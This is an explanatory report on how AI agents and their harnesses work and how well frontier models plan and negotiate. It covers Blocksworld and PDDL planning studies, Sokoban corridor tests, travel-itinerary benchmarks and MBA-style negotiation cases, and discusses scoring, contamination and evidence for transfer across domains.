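# How well AI agents plan, negotiate and write code, and whether they reason across domains

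## What an agent is and what reasoning across domains means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions one at a time. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, gets the result, and chooses again until it stops. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a person after each answer, an agent can work for hours or days with little or no help. Developers now use agents on software, spreadsheets, legal documents and scientific data, often with the same model for all of them.

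A domain is a field of tasks with its own facts, methods and standards of success. A model that does well in many domains may reason across them, or it may have learned each one separately. People use "reasoning across domains" for at least four different abilities. A model can have one without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words stored as numbers. The model uses the tokens so far, called the context, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes a model as a function, y = LM(c), from a context c to an output y. The function keeps nothing from one call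 to the next, so any information a model uses for a task must be in the context or in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network.

Developers set the weights by training, which starts with pretraining. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%. Predicting the next word in chemistry textbooks and court judgments takes some knowledge of chemistry and law, so pretraining teaches the model about many fields.

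In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is easiest when a program can do the grading, as it can for arithmetic with a known answer or code with tests. A negotiation or a business plan has no such checker, which is one reason to ask whether the skill a model gains from code carries over to other work.

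Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The written steps become part of the context, and the model uses them to calculate later tokens. For 17 × 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then add the two, instead of producing 408 in one go. On hard problems, the steps can run to pages of trial calculations, checks and abandoned approaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that recent gains had come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models larger. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* also describes reasoning models as central to the last two years' progress. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that users cannot turn off reasoning in Anthropic's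 newest model. Because the written steps are not a full record of what the network computes, and fluent steps can still end in a wrong answer, a model's results are better evidence of its ability than how convincing its reasoning sounds.

### How a harness turns a model into an agent

A model by itself can only return text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, passes on its actions and manages what goes into the context. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the shorthand "agent = model + harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness more strictly, requiring a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, context management, and controls such as limits and checks. All four must operate during the task, which excludes the "evaluation harness", a program that scores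 the work afterwards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its guide to the agent loop. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and a test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the output. The harness sends the model this request with a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds the tests. Once both are in the context, it outputs a correction to auth.ts and a request to run the tests again, and this time all three pass. The model then outputs a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends because that output contains no request for a tool.

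The weights stayed the same throughout. The model could correct the file on the third pass and not on the first because by then the context held the error messages and the code. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same mechanism in OpenAI's coding agent, where each new prompt consists of the entire previous prompt with the latest results at the end. (Anthropic counts every pass as a "turn" and Bolin counts the whole run as one, so turn counts from different products are not comparable.)

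Developers have had this loop since soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, but it worked badly at first. AutoGPT, an early agent, asked GPT-4 how to start on a goal, then repeatedly asked what to do next. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* (2025) recounts that it repeated actions that had already failed and lost track of what it was doing. Developers have since trained models for long tasks, and models can take in far more text. A model's context window is the most text it can handle in one call. The original GPT-4 had a window of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words, and the leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens.

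A long job can use up even a million tokens of context. The harness then replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. Simpler settings, such as the turn limit, also matter. A limit of two turns would have stopped the test-fixing run before the model made its correction. A score therefore measures the model and the harness together. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports a problem on which GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 gave a correct one in 44 minutes inside a harness that pairs a proof-writer with a checker. However, Liu works on such harnesses and selected the case.

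### Benchmarks, full passes and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Anthropic's engineers call each attempt at a task a trial and run several, because a model's output varies between attempts. A grader, often a program or another model, scores the result. Graders make mistakes. The same engineers describe a run that failed its test as written, although the model had found a better solution for the user. The *International AI Safety Report* notes an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

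The scoring rule can greatly change an agent's result. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each, independently of the rest. Its average partial credit is 95%, but its full-pass rate, the share of tasks on which it meets every requirement, is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists a similar gap for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, where it scored 89% with partial credit and 55% under strict scoring. Which score matters depends on the job. A report with nine good charts out of ten may still be useful, but a payment to the wrong account has failed even if every other detail is right.

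Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, so a right answer may come from memory. It can be hard to notice. Early in 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. Liu recounts that one of them, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad. The proof was correct, but that doesn't show whether the model worked it out or reproduced it from training data. Test-makers reduce the risk by writing new questions and keeping them private.

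### The strongest public models in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and all three released new ones in November 2026. Researchers call models at this level frontier models. The release dates below come from TecAdmin.

| Model | Maker | Released in 2026 | Intended use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | the hardest technical work |
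| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | long, difficult projects |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 November | general use at a low price |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | the hardest projects |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November | everyday work |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | faster work near Carbon's level |

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has vetted. Many published results are for slightly older models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra dates from September and is a different model from GPT-6.2 Astra. Other makers were some way behind in late October. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that, on an index of nine evaluations, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 50, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 and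 xAI's Grok 4.7 34.

No model leads on every test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 beats Carbon on the coding test FrontierSWE v2, 69.9% to 61.2%, but trails it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, 51.4% to 53.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. That lead is measured in partial credit, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks while Fable's covers only 113.

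### Four meanings of reasoning across domains

Breadth is one system performing well in many separate fields. A tester can measure it by setting a standard for each field, such as the pass mark for human professionals, and counting the fields in which the system meets it. An average score is a poor measure because it can hide a weak field. A model that scores 95% in four fields and 20% in a fifth still averages 80%. Failures in ordinary fields that the usual tests leave out also count against breadth. The *International AI Safety Report* calls current abilities "jagged" because systems excel on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks.

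Integration means combining knowledge and skills from several fields within one task. Success on a task is evidence of integration only if the task depends on that combination, so that a fact from one field changes the right answer in another. A model that can do each part separately but fails the whole task has breadth without integration.

Transfer means that training in one field improves performance in another. A high score in the second field does not show what caused it, so testing for transfer requires comparing versions of a model with and without the training in question. If both versions perform equally well in the second field, that counts against transfer, at least for that pair of fields. So does a gain that disappears once the trainers remove training material that belonged to the second field.

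Adaptation is working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment while acting in it. For example, an agent might have to buy supplies through an ordering system with no manual. The system rejects orders for 10 and 30 units without explanation but accepts one for 50, and from then on the agent orders in fifties. Improvement within a single run is evidence of adaptation if the model could not have seen the rules in training. If the agent kept ordering 10 units, that would be evidence against adaptation. An agent that orders 50 on its first attempt may already have known the rule, so its success is not evidence either way.

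### Three hard cases

A model can pass both a law exam and a chemistry exam without reasoning across the two subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that leading systems perform at or above expert level on undergraduate examinations in both. This result shows only breadth, because no question on the law exam requires chemistry. A lawyer and a chemist, each answering only the questions in their own subject, would earn the same marks. We also can't tell from the marks whether studying one subject helped the model with the other, because the training data included plenty of both.

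Suppose a model has to price a chemical plant under a contract. The design uses an ordinary steel reactor, and the builder's first estimate is $40 million. The mixture may corrode steel, in which case an alloy reactor would add $5 million. The draft contract lets the builder pass on extra material costs only if it reports them within 30 days of signing, but the corrosion test takes 45 days. A cautious quote therefore has to allow for the $5 million from the start. Getting the price right takes integration, because a model that considered only the chemistry would expect to bill for the alloy later, and one that considered only the contract would not know that an alloy might be needed.

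Testing the chemistry and the law separately can show whether the combined job requires more than the two skills on their own. Suppose the model gets the chemistry wrong in 10% of such jobs and the law wrong in 10% when each is tested alone. Those errors can explain failure in at most 20% of the combined jobs. If the model fails half of them, at least 30 percentage points of failure come from putting the parts together. The tester can also change the notice period from 30 days to 60 and see whether the model now leaves the $5 million out of its opening quote, as it should.

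The remaining case is a model that trains on code and gets better at scheduling, such as assigning nurses to shifts. To test for transfer, a researcher trains one copy of a model on code and another for just as long on something else, then gives both the same new scheduling problems. If the code-trained copy solves 60% and the other 45%, the gain from code is 15 points. But writing a scheduler is a common programming exercise, so part of that gain may come from direct practice at scheduling. The researcher has to remove such exercises from the training data and run the comparison again. If the gain shrinks to 2 points, most of the original gain came from that practice rather than from transfer.

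Company announcements rarely include this kind of comparison. On RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic reports 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company also says the new model is better at controlling robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. These results are consistent with transfer, but successive commercial models can differ in many ways, and without a copy that lacked the relevant training, nobody outside the company can tell which difference caused the improvement.

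## Planning a sequence of actions

Planning means choosing in advance a sequence of actions that will turn the present situation into a desired one. Most research on how well language models plan uses puzzles with exact rules, because a program can then check every step of an answer. These puzzles are simpler than most real work because nothing changes unless the planner changes it, and the planner knows every rule from the start. A shopkeeper, by contrast, has to deal with prices and customers that change on their own, and a newcomer to an unfamiliar game has to discover its rules.

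### A planning task worked by hand

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of a planning task. A state is the set of facts true at one moment. A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), the facts that must be true before it can happen. Its effects are the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). An action is possible in state s if s contains all of pre(a). It removes del(a) from s and then adds add(a), so the new state is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A valid plan is a sequence in which every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal.

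The most common test case is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. The hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing sits on top of it. It can put the block down on the table or on another clear block. Suppose that A and B are on the table and C is on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. This plan works:

| Step | Action | Why it is possible | Arrangement afterwards |
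| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lift C off A | C is clear, the hand is empty | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put C on the table | The hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear, the hand is empty | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Put B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | A on the table, B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear, the hand is empty | B on C, A in the hand |
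| 6 | Put A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A on B, B on C |

A plan that begins by picking up A is invalid because C is on top of it. A more tempting mistake is to put A on B as soon as A is clear, which achieves half the goal in four actions. A then has to come off again so that B can move, and the whole plan, though valid, takes ten actions. The minimum is six, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

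### PDDL and classical planners

Researchers write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file defines the kinds of facts and the actions, and a task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. ("Domain" therefore has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere: Blocksworld is one domain and Sokoban another.) This is how a domain file defines lifting one block off another:

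```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

A program called a validator can check whether any proposed plan works under these rules. Finding a plan is much harder. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, five in 501 and ten in about 59 million. Classical planners, which are search programs that don't use a language model, therefore need a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal so that they can try the promising ones first.

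One such estimate, h_add, assumes that actions never make anything false. In the three-block task, the hand therefore still counts as empty after it lifts C, so it can pick up A without putting C down. Under that assumption, getting A onto B takes three actions and getting B onto C takes two. h_add adds these to get five, which is close to the true minimum of six. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared h_add with the length of the shortest plan in three domains and found an average rank correlation of 0.93.

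Some planners look for any valid plan and others for a shortest one, which researchers call optimal. In Blocksworld, a valid plan is easy to find because the planner can always put every block on the table and build the goal from the bottom up. To find a shortest plan, the planner must work out which blocks can stay where they are and make sure that no shorter sequence exists.

### The case that language models could not plan

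Between 2022 and 2024, several influential studies concluded that language models could not plan. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made the best-known case, largely with a benchmark called PlanBench, on which models failed even small Blocksworld tasks. The benchmark also had a "Mystery" version of Blocksworld, with the same rules but uninformative names for the actions and facts. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which only matches symbols, but it makes the tasks harder for a model that relies on having read about blocks and tables. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that some early models solved none of the renamed tasks.

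Valmeekam's group took these failures as evidence that models retrieve roughly suitable text instead of working out how each action changes the state. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models could still help with planning if other programs checked their proposals, an arrangement known as LLM-Modulo.

OpenAI's o1-preview was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam's group tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. According to *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), which cites the results, o1-preview solved 10–12% of the puzzles by itself and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo arrangement.

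### Frontier models against the best planners

In a study revised in 2026 to include newer models, Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest models now match classical planners. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks for each, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run past 1,000 steps.

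Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write a search program or call a planner. The validator VAL then checked its plan. Three classical planners attempted the same tasks with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The strongest overall was Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45. Its third column shows the best result among the three planners in each domain.

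| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Best of three planners | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children with allergies) | 23 | 31 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images on a planet) | 31 | 34 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
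| Sokoban | 22 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (fetching spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 253 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times. Without them, the model would solve 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 181. A user could run all three planners on every task and keep any solution found, which would solve at least 253 tasks. The model is therefore better described as level with the best planners than as ahead of them.

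Even so, newer models solve far more of these tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for the lift, has 1,729 steps. If errors at each step were independent, a model would need a per-step error rate below about 1 in 2,500 to have an even chance of completing a plan that long.

### Replacing every name with a random string

A model can't recall the answers to new tasks, but it may still recall how to solve that type of task, because Blocksworld and Sokoban are decades old and plenty of text explains how to solve them. Corrêa and colleagues therefore gave the models a second version of every task, in which random strings replace the names of all actions, facts and objects. The rules keep their structure, so each valid plan for the original task corresponds to a valid plan for the disguised one.

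The effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 tasks to 231 (6%), GPT-5 from 205 to 152 (26%), DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93 (41%) and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

Recognising the domain gave Gemini no visible advantage when the names were disguised. It might have done, because a puzzle about pushing things around a grid still has the structure of Sokoban, whatever the names. Corrêa and colleagues could check because Google lets users see the model's reasoning. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its score had depended on recognition, it should have dropped sharply in the last four. It lost 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved there with ordinary names,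 4 in one domain and 1 in each of the others. In the domains it recognised, it also lost a net 7, out of 104.

This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan from the rules alone, but the model may have used a familiar method without naming the domain in its written reasoning. With one attempt per task, differences of a few tasks could also be due to chance, which may explain why it did better on the disguised version of Transport. The finding does not extend to models in general. Debnath and colleagues renamed the facts in Blocksworld a few at a time, on small tasks that take at most 12 steps. Their model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40% with every fact renamed, a relative loss about as large as DeepSeek-R1's. Their model never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that were impossible at that point in the plan.

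### What classical planners still do better

The planners' largest lead is in Rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline, solved 34. Rovers tasks involve up to 29 vehicles, and LAMA's plans for them have up to 1,194 steps. Plan length alone does not explain the gap, because Gemini solved 36 of the lift tasks, whose plans are even longer.

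Classical planners also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically solve a task in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. For a company that already has its problem written in PDDL, this difference is probably reason enough to choose a classical planner.

A classical planner can also come with guarantees. It is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model is neither sound nor complete. A validator makes up for the lack of soundness, because the user can discard any plan that fails the check, but not for the lack of completeness. When a model fails to find a plan, the user still doesn't know whether one exists.

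Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt from there, which is easy but can waste moves. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied whether models can find the shortest plans. They built Blocksworld tasks in which the blocks needed for the goal start in separate towers, which makes the length of the shortest plan easy to calculate. Each block on top of a needed block takes two actions to clear away, and each needed block after the first takes two actions to stack. If three needed blocks have four, two and one blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 7 + 2 × 2 = 18 actions.

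Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro matched this minimum on some tasks with over 100 needed blocks, while LAMA began to fail or to produce longer plans at about 25. A planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit. On this set of tasks, Gemini found a valid plan about 58% of the time and a shortest plan only 21% of the time, although the paper's summary describes its precision as near-perfect. When the researchers put two needed blocks in each tower, so that the order of clearing mattered, the model found a shortest plan only 10% of the time, and valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

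The formula amounts to a recipe (clear each needed block, then stack them in order) that a short program could carry out without any search. The model followed it accurately over hundreds of steps, which is impressive, but this doesn't show that it can find the shortest plan when there is no recipe, which takes a different skill.

### Corridors that defeat some models

Monti and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a long plan when there was almost nothing to work out. Their benchmark, SokoBench, reduces Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The only solution is to move in one direction the right number of times. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long and have four orientations. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B did well on short corridors, got steadily worse once the solution took more than about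 25 moves, and almost always failed on the longest.

The models probably fail on long corridors because they lose count of the squares. A model with a 2% chance of losing count at each square would get through 25 squares 60% of the time and through 100 squares only 13% of the time. On long corridors the models also often repeated the same piece of reasoning until they hit the token limit. Having GPT-5-mini write the puzzle in PDDL for a classical planner to solve helped less than one might expect, because in many cases the model described the corridor wrongly and the planner solved a different puzzle.

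In the first version of their paper, Monti and colleagues attributed the failures to "inherent architectural limitations", but in the published version they attribute them to errors that accumulate when a model writes out its answer in one pass. Later results favour this narrower explanation. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested other models without tools on corridors of 90 to 100 squares. GPT-5 solved 34%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 78% and Gemini 3 Flash 76%, compared with about 13% for GPT-5-mini in the original study. A limit common to all language models would not produce such different scores.

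La Malfa and colleagues also went back to PlanBench. Without tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks and at least 96% in each of three other PlanBench domains. GPT-5.4 managed 33% on Mystery Blocksworld and averaged 28% across the four domains. The smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, so GPT-5.4's low scores probably have more to do with how it was set up than with the most it can do. (Another model graded the answers, and when it graded the same set three times, the score moved by as much as 12 points.)

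Their own system has a model write the task in PDDL, repairs the PDDL over several rounds, then passes it to a classical planner. This raised GPT-5.4's PlanBench average from 28% to 97.5%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the long corridors from 78% to 20%. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with the classical planner Fast Downward and concluded that models need to be combined with a planner to perform consistently. The corridor results show the weakness of this approach, since the planner's guarantees cover only the problem as the model wrote it.

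### Questions about what can never happen

ACPBench Hard tests the separate judgements that a classical planner makes while building a plan. Kokel and colleagues wrote 1,040 questions of eight kinds, covering 13 domains. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and the newest, OpenAI's gpt-oss models from 2025. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The table shows six of the eight kinds of question, each with a correct answer for the three-block task above. The scores for Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models Huang and colleagues tested, are with step-by-step reasoning turned on.

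| Question | Correct answer in the three-block task | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does this action change? | Lifting C makes A clear, among other changes | 89% | 76% |
| Where does this plan first fail? | If it starts by picking up A, at step 1 | 26% | 93% |
| Which fact can never become true? | C is on C | 66% | 57% |
| Which fact must become true in every plan? | A is clear | 56% | 54% |
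| Which actions are possible now? | Lift C off A, pick up B | 44% | 39% |
| Which action can never become possible? | Put C on C | 12% | 7% |

Some of the low scores come from the way the test works. A model asked to list the possible actions gets no credit if it misses one or includes one that isn't possible. Kokel and colleagues also stopped most models after 1,000 tokens, which is very little for a model that reasons in writing. DeepSeek R1 scored 5% on listing the possible actions, but it solved 157 of the 360 full planning tasks in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, which it could not have done without knowing which actions were possible.

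The other weakness looks more real. Huang and colleagues fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers, and the best fit separated two abilities, following the effects of single actions and surveying everything that could or could not happen from a given state. The chance of a correct answer is the chance of success on the first part times the chance of success on the second, p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂). θ is the AI model's level on each ability, b is how hard the question is on that ability, and σ turns the difference into a probability. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and 10% on the second gets the question right 9% of the time, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first ability improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but the second barely changed.

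Huang and colleagues then tried to find the source of the difficulty. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable states, its score on questions about facts that can never become true rose from 57% to 70%. When they had it write a program to produce the list, the score fell to 35%, mostly because the programs encoded the task wrongly. Whenever a program produced a correct list, the final answer was also correct. They did not test the largest commercial models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so models larger than those they studied may be better at producing the list.

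A model can score poorly on these questions and still write good plans. A plan needs only one suitable action at each step, and a model can find one without considering everything that could happen. Considering all the possibilities matters when no plan can reach the goal, because the planner has to recognise that and stop looking.

### Trips, meetings and calendars

Everyday planning often depends more on satisfying many conditions at once than on ordering actions. Google's Natural Plan benchmark contains three kinds of such problem: finding a free slot in several calendars, meeting friends around a city, and visiting several cities by direct flights. La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, without tools, solved 93%, 84% and 98% of them, respectively. GPT-5.4 solved 83% and 85% of the first two kinds but only 5% of the trip problems. When they examined the low trip scores, they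 found an ambiguity in how the answer key counts travel days. The key counts a travel day in both cities, while OpenAI's models counted it only in the city of departure, so GPT-5.4's 5% score is weak evidence of how well it plans.

In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in which agents have to look up their own information. An agent searches an invented but consistent database of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars, and must return a complete itinerary. A program checks up to nine requirements, including that every booking exists, that the traveller can get from place to place in time and that the total fits the budget. Of the 800 requests, 533 have a solution. GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models, met every requirement on 46.2% of those. The median model did so on 6.6%, and the worst on none.

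GPT-5.6 failed most often to meet the traveller's unstated needs. It met them in only 46.3% of cases, but met each of the other requirements in at least 86.7%. When a request mentions that the traveller is elderly, disabled or bringing children, the bookings must offer a fixed list of facilities that the benchmark links to that description. Weaker models also failed at basic logistics. The worst model produced impossible same-day journeys in 93.8% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the best.

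Qi and colleagues argue that every shortfall is the agent's fault, because people checked a perfect answer for each request. But even though a suitable itinerary exists, a careful travel agent who saw only the request might not have guessed the same list of facilities. Some of GPT-5.6's failures on unstated needs may therefore reflect disagreement about what a traveller needs. The difficulty still matters in practice, because real customers leave things out too, but an agent that can ask questions could find out what they need, and this test does not measure that ability.

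## Negotiating with people and with other agents

A negotiator, unlike a planner solving a puzzle, faces another party who also acts, wants something different and keeps some facts private. Researchers have had agents bargain with people, other models and programs over prices, job terms and second-hand goods. Many of these tests have exact scores because a formula can calculate what the agreed terms are worth to each side.

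### Creating value and claiming it

A negotiator's walk-away alternative, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), is the best outcome available without a deal, such as another job offer. The reservation price is the price at which a deal is worth as much as walking away. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 for a bicycle and the seller will take no less than $60. The prices between those limits form the zone of possible agreement. At $70, the buyer gains $30 and the seller $10, so the buyer claims 75% of the $40 surplus. Any other price in the zone would divide the same $40 differently. If the seller wanted at least $110, there would be no zone, and both sides should leave without a deal.

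Negotiators can also create value when there are several issues. Suppose a publisher and an author are dividing the rights to a book. The film rights are worth 80 to the publisher and 40 to the author, and the translation rights are worth 40 to the publisher and 80 to the author.

| Agreement | Publisher gets | Author gets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split both rights in half | 40 + 20 = 60 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 120 |
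| Film to the publisher, translation to the author | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Translation to the publisher, film to the author | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The even split wastes a quarter of the possible value, though it looks fair. If each side could get 50 elsewhere, the even split gives them a combined surplus of only 20 over walking away, compared with 60 from the trade. The agreement in the last row would leave both sides worse off than no deal.

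To find the trade, each side has to learn which rights matter more to the other, but revealing too much can leave a side worse off. If the publisher learns that the author would settle for anything above 50, it can demand the film rights and a quarter of the translation rights. The publisher then gets more, 90 to the author's 60, although the total falls to 150.

### Business-school cases

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five cases adapted from business school negotiation courses. The two parties exchange messages for up to six rounds, and each has private instructions on what it wants and what it must refuse. A formula then scores the final contract. The researchers narrowed 326 models to 13, mostly by screening out those that could not reliably complete a negotiation. They collected over 25,000 negotiations between models, plus 167 sessions with students at the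 end of an MBA negotiation course.

Two of the cases concern only a price, one for clearing storm debris and one for a small building. Two are job offers, one with six issues and one with seven. In the six-issue case, a candidate with debts values a signing bonus more than the same amount of salary, up to a limit, and the recruiter cares more about the candidate's division and city. The remaining case is a licence for a health product, with one payment now and another if regulators approve it. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the company. For example, if the inventor put the chance at 80% and the company put it at 30%, a $10 million bonus on approval would have an expected value of $8 million to the inventor and an expected cost of $3 million to the company. Both would therefore want more of the payment to depend on approval.

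The six-issue job offer negotiation measured how much value a pair could create together. Twenty-three pairs of students played it, and each model played it against a copy of itself. The scores below are shares of the maximum possible surplus. Some runs used an extra harness, with one part that tracked what each side appeared to want and another that set goals and tactics for the next round.

| Pair | Without the extra harness | With the extra harness |
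| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Students | 0.874 | – |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without the extra harness, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, and several models, including Claude Opus 4.5, did significantly worse. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. The harness raised scores by about 0.1 for the weaker models and 0.01 for GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues think this suggests the best models already have the skills the harness supplies. That may be right, but GPT-5 had only 0.04 left to gain, so this case could not have shown a large improvement.

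These scores don't measure how hard each model bargains. Two copies of a model may interpret each other's hints the same way, which helps them find trades they would miss with a different partner. Zhu and colleagues also used this pairing to screen out models that could not finish a negotiation, so the 13 that remained are not typical of language models.

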